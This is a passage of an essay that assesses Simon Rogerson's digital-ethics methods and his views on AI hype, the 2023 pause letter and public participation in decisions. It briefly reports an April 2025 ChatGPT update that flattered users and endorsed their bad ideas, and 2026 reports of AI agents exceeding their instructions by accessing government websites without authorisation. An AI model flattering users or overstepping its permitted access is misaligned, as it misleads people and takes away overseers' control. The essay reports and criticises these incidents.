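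DIODE has two larger problems. First, it assesses only the product, and leaves the conduct of the people building it to professional codes or their personal morality. If codes are as weak as Merkel argued, DIODE relies on support that may not be there. Second, its checklist requires reasons only for a cross, so a user can tick a box without explaining why. Many of the ticks are supposed to correspond to a document, such as a stakeholder chart or a risk assessment, which makes cheating harder. But a company can write a poor risk assessment too, and outsiders would seldom see it because, according to the paper, companies would report most project assessments only to "appropriate stakeholders".

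Early testers liked the thinking behind DIODE. All of them had some grounding in commercial ethics, so the first tests left out the lay users who needed the method most. Several testers doubted that such users could teach themselves the method.

### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

Both methods depend on foresight. SoDIS adds tasks to prevent "anticipated problems", and DIODE's project checklist covers the parties who "could foreseeably be affected". But the makers of a learning system may find out what it does only by running it. A model might learn to underrate chest pain in women, for example, even though no task in the project plan called for it. A team can therefore complete every step honestly and still miss such a fault.

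The objection is strongest when a team does the assessment only once, before training. The team can still discover behaviour that appears after training if it tests the trained model before release and repeats the assessment with the results. Both methods allow this. Szejko and Ryba describe the SoDIS Project Auditor as a tool for use throughout a project's life, and Harris and colleagues say users can keep a DIODE record as a "living assessment" and revise it as circumstances change.

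Behaviour that appears only in use is harder to deal with. Patients might learn which answers get them an appointment and exaggerate their symptoms, and the retrained model would learn from the exaggerations. DIODE acknowledges that people put technology to unexpected uses. It cites email and text messaging, whose popularity surprised the network companies, and suggests a fresh project assessment when a new use emerges. But somebody has to notice the new use first. DIODE asks assessors to say what would make them reopen a decision, yet its five stages include no monitoring after release and give nobody the power to withdraw the system. A SoDIS team could add both as tasks, but would have to think of them itself.

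One of Rogerson's general aims for digital technology is to "favour the reversible over the irreversible", which helps even when people can't predict what will go wrong. For the health check, it would mean starting with a few surgeries, keeping the old appointment system running and making sure staff can switch the model off. He does not develop this principle for AI, and it has limits. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a company can't withdraw it as it could one that runs only on its own servers.

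An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how much depends on a company's response to warnings. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company later explained that its quantitative tests had looked good, and that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Practical wisdom might have led OpenAI to take their unease seriously. The mistake did less damage than it could have done because the release was reversible.

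### Information provenance

In 2005 Rogerson also called for building information provenance into search engines, a record of where information came from and where and how someone had altered it. Readers could use this record to decide how far to trust a claim before acting on it. In 2023 he wrote, "It never happened!" He was returning to the idea because the writer Nina Schick had proposed provenance as a remedy for the problems of generative AI. He argued that ChatGPT builds its answers from statistical patterns in data that probably contain many falsehoods, and that visible content authentication would let people decide whether to trust ChatGPT.

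This conflates a record that a machine produced a piece of content with a record of where the claims in it came from. The first is valuable for a photograph that may be fake, but it is of little use to someone talking to ChatGPT, who already knows that a machine wrote the answer and wants to know whether it is true. Rogerson wanted search engines to provide the second, which is much harder to supply for a chatbot because a sentence built from patterns in billions of documents may have no single origin. A chatbot that searches the web can provide part of this record by linking to the pages it used, though readers still have to check that the pages support the answer.

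Companies and legislators have mostly worked on the first kind. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others set up the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021. Its open standard attaches a signed history to a file, recording what made it and how people edited it. The history is easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't keep it, and a file without one may still be genuine.

Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry both visible labels and hidden ones in the file data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a form that machines can detect. This requirement was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. A California law passed in 2025 comes closer to Rogerson's original request. From January 2027, twenty-two years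 after that request, it requires large platforms, including search engines, to detect provenance data in the content they distribute and tell users when it is present. This data would still help users more in learning how a picture was made than in judging whether a sentence is true.

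## AI hype, the 2023 pause letter and the public's part in decisions

An organisation that uses SoDIS or DIODE may consult other people but still makes the decision itself. Rogerson thinks wider society should share in deciding what companies and governments build. He argues that the opposite is happening with AI, because suppliers and politicians promote it as a first choice for many problems and pay little attention to its long-term effects.

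### The bandwagon

In a May 2023 article for De Montfort University, Rogerson called AI a "technological bandwagon". He objected that people choose the technology before comparing it with other solutions. For example, a minister or supplier might settle on a chatbot for a council with long waiting lists for social care. The council might instead need more staff or a shorter application form, and the chatbot may be the least useful thing it could buy.

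He names no AI project that anyone chose in this way, so the charge rests on his general impression. He is more concrete in the article's next item, where he criticises a television advert in which a young woman wearing AirPods crosses a road without noticing the traffic. The product does what Apple promises, and the danger comes from where she uses it. His complaint about AI similarly concerns how people sell and use the technology more than whether it works.

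Rogerson also sees potential benefits in AI. Later in 2023, he wrote in *Practical digital ethics* that research projects using AI to monitor patients from admission to home aftercare could have "a huge positive impact" on healthcare.

Rogerson's outlook was gloomier by September 2024. According to the announcement of his online lecture that month, "commercial and political imperatives" have driven an evolution in digital technology that has little regard for society as a whole and is "seemingly unstoppable". In May 2023, an open letter about AI had led him to think that people were starting to stop this evolution.

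### What the pause letter asked for

The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. If they would not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

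Rogerson quoted the institute's view that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. The institute added that this confidence "must be well justified". Clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code similarly requires a "well-founded belief", but it requires this before approval, whereas the institute wanted the confidence before training. Rogerson, who helped write the Code, did not mention the resemblance.

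Rogerson inaccurately summarised the letter as a proposal "to pause AI development for six months". The Future of Life Institute had written that the proposal did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) also excluded systems already on the market from the pause and described the companies affected as "a very small pool of actors". This matters to Rogerson's argument because the bandwagon consists largely of organisations adopting AI, and a hospital or a ministry could have gone on buying GPT-4 throughout the pause.

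Rogerson also wrote that decisions about development "should involve wider society". The institute wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make them. It left the safety protocols to labs and experts, and asked developers to work with policymakers on new regulators, liability for harm and other measures. Elected governments would therefore have had a role, but the institute proposed no public consultation or vote. Rogerson's reading is defensible if a legislature counts as wider society, but he seems to have read some of his own view into the letter.

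Rogerson understated the letter's support when he put the signatories at around 1,000 "AI-associated leaders". Fortune had reported more than 1,100 on 29 March (Kahn, 2023), and the institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, eleven days before Rogerson's article appeared. He also overstated how much of the support came from AI leaders, since some signatories, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari and an author of children's books, had little to do with AI.

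### The letter's critics

The institute's letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in its first footnote. This 2021 paper argues that a large language model strings likely words together without understanding them. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes a reply from the paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but thought these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds".

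Their objection was partly about whose problems get attention. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought it unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Its summary attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and recommends that regulators concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

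This is closer to Rogerson's usual position than the letter he praised. He has insisted for years that it is people who make and abuse digital technology, and he worries about its adoption, which the pause would not have restricted.

The Future of Life Institute replied that people could be concerned about both present and future harms. It suggested measuring a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it, which a regulator could check. On hype, it said it was assuming that AI could match the best humans at almost any task, sooner than many expected, and conceded that it might be wrong.

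Other critics objected to the pause itself. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued that only governments could make every lab stop, and that halting a technology they did not understand would set a terrible precedent. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis objected that the limit matched OpenAI's product exactly and that the pause would give other companies, including several that employed signatories, time to catch up.

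The institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. But it also said the new rules and regulators would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause long enough to produce them might therefore have given rivals time to benefit, and the institute's only good answer to that was to include all the leading labs.

### Rejecting hype and welcoming the letter

Rogerson attacked hype and welcomed the letter in a single paragraph. The two positions are compatible if hype means exaggerating AI's benefits to society. A doctor can likewise object both to a drug's dangerous side effects and to the company overselling it. The institute doubted that the labs could justify their confidence in larger models, which fits Rogerson's complaint about short-term thinking.

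Criticizing AI hype is harder to combine with supporting the pause letter if hype means exaggerating what AI can do. The Future of Life Institute based much of its case on machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", whereas Rogerson wrote in January 2025 that current models were "still not really thinking". He could still want a pause, because software can ruin people's lives without being able to think, as Horizon did. But he would then be supporting the institute's request for different reasons, and in 2023 he did not separate the request from the institute's reasons for it.

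### No pause in 2023, and OpenAI's own in 2026

Rogerson was right that the bandwagon "has been challenged!", but the six-month pause did not take place. Six days before his article came out, Google announced that it was training its Gemini model, and in July 2023 Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company. The technology news site The Decoder later concluded that the letter had made headlines but had "no impact on the pace of the industry".

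In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely. The statement is closer to what Rogerson had read into the 2023 letter, because it makes public consent a condition. It does not specify how to measure that consent.

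OpenAI, a leading lab, did later pause some of its training, but it acted alone. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI attributed the halt to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

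Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that a second pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

These pauses weaken the claim that a lab cannot risk stopping, because OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays". They do little to advance Rogerson's claim that society should share in the decision, because OpenAI itself chose what to halt, set the standard for resuming and judged whether it had met it. Its rivals were free to carry on. Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).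 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then talked at a staff meeting about a voluntary pause that rival labs would join, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement might be difficult.

At the end of November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, quotes their two principles in a piece of the same title, that the limits should evolve and that companies should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which would constrain a company if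 someone outside it had to be satisfied with the safeguards. Otherwise, the decision would stay where it was in September.

### Doubting capability and doubting benefit

By late 2026 it was no longer reasonable to dismiss AI as a product that doesn't work. That September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that with the right tools and access, the company's model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors had put "human-competitive intelligence" in scornful quotation marks. That part of their criticism no longer holds up, and neither does any version of Rogerson's bandwagon charge that depends on AI being weak.

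Rogerson's 2023 criticism mostly doesn't depend on how capable AI is. A model's skill at finding security flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. A council with a waiting list may still need social workers more than it needs the best chatbot. Greater capability strengthens part of his case, because politicians will find it easier to treat AI as the first choice when it visibly succeeds at difficult tasks.

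### The case against reactive legislation

In his article for Computer Weekly, Rogerson complains that Britain's Online Safety Bill came too late. He describes technological advances as "meteoric" and the laws that follow as "pedestrian", a gap that leaves people exposed on "lawless frontiers" such as the online world. He does not name anyone the Bill came too late to protect, but the best-known case is Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in 2017. A coroner later found that material about self-harm on social media had contributed to her death. The Bill became law in October 2023, and its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025.

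The British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980 why early law may regulate the wrong thing. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology and changing it has become difficult. Ng's objection to a government moratorium was a version of the argument that society does not yet know what to change.

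However, waiting doesn't guarantee that a law will cover the right technologies. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social networks and search engines, after years of evidence about both. A chatbot that talked to one user at a time and did not search the web fell largely outside it, although ChatGPT was almost a year old when the Act passed. Legislators can reduce the risk of such gaps by imposing duties that do not depend on a particular technology, such as a duty to test a product for dangers to children before selling it.

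Rogerson proposes that developers give early warnings, which is more careful than simply legislating sooner because legislators would have some evidence to work from. But warnings only help if someone with authority is willing to act on them, and in 2026 the warnings arrived and binding rules did not always follow. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute acknowledged that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, but added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

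### Education, stories and poems

Rogerson expects timely law only after "a widespread mind shift", which he thinks education must bring about. He wants digital education to start at an early age and continue throughout life, and to develop "virtue, wisdom and humility" as well as technical skill. He includes everybody because, as he puts it in *Reimagining digital technology for everybody*, we are all technologists "to a lesser or greater degree". For the same reason, the last book of his trilogy uses stories and poems. A story about a man who cannot book a doctor's appointment online might reach people who don't read conference papers.

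In *Practical digital ethics*, Rogerson gives three examples of people who suffer from unethical technology: a junior engineer whose employer presses for unethical but profitable work, a young adult tormented by cyberbullies, and a hesitant user of a badly designed public website. Education could help the engineer recognise the problem and the bullies behave better. It would do much less for the website user, who needs a better website. In her case, the people who most need teaching are those who commissioned the site, but they may already know it is bad and have decided not to pay for repairs.

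Rogerson offers no evidence that public education has changed what companies build. Education could plausibly influence companies through voters, customers and future engineers, but it would be slow, and he complains that legislation is already too slow.

### The West Midlands Police ethics committee

Outside scrutiny can work faster, and Rogerson has taken part in it. In 2022 he joined the ethics committee that advises on the work of the Data Analytics Lab at West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area. The lab's staff build statistical and machine-learning tools from police records. The force and the region's elected Police and Crime Commissioner set up the committee in 2019. Its independent members can recommend that a project go ahead, change or stop, but the chief constable decides. The public can read the committee's minutes.

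One of its cases dates from 2020, two years before Rogerson joined. West Midlands Police was leading a national project, with Home Office money, to build a tool called Most Serious Violence, which was meant to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife within the next two years. The developers found a coding error, and after they corrected it the predictions were far less accurate than they had believed. Wired reported in August 2020 that the experts reviewing the tool's ethics had unanimously rejected it and that the police had stopped developing it in that form. The police had not used it in any operation.

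This is a good result, but it was an easy test of the committee's influence, because the tool had already failed to do its job and the police gave up little by agreeing. A harder test would be an accurate tool that senior officers wanted and the committee thought unjust. The chief constable could then ignore the committee's advice, although the published minutes would make that embarrassing.

AI companies have given outsiders a similar role, but with less openness. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. Evaluators who depend on a company for access are in a weaker position than a police committee whose minutes are public.

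Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, would have called all of this tokenism. In 1969 she ranked forms of public participation by how much power they gave citizens, and she placed informing people, consulting them and letting them advise below the forms that gave them real power. Her ranking is crude, since public, well-argued advice can change a decision, but the distinction is useful for seeing what Rogerson's proposals lack. Education and advice let the public influence those who decide, but not refuse a system that a company or a police force is determined to use.

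To have a part in decisions about AI, people need binding power, such as a law requiring a police force to get an elected body's consent before it uses a predictive tool. Juries already have such power. In Florida, a jury ordered Tesla to pay damages over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, six years after it happened.
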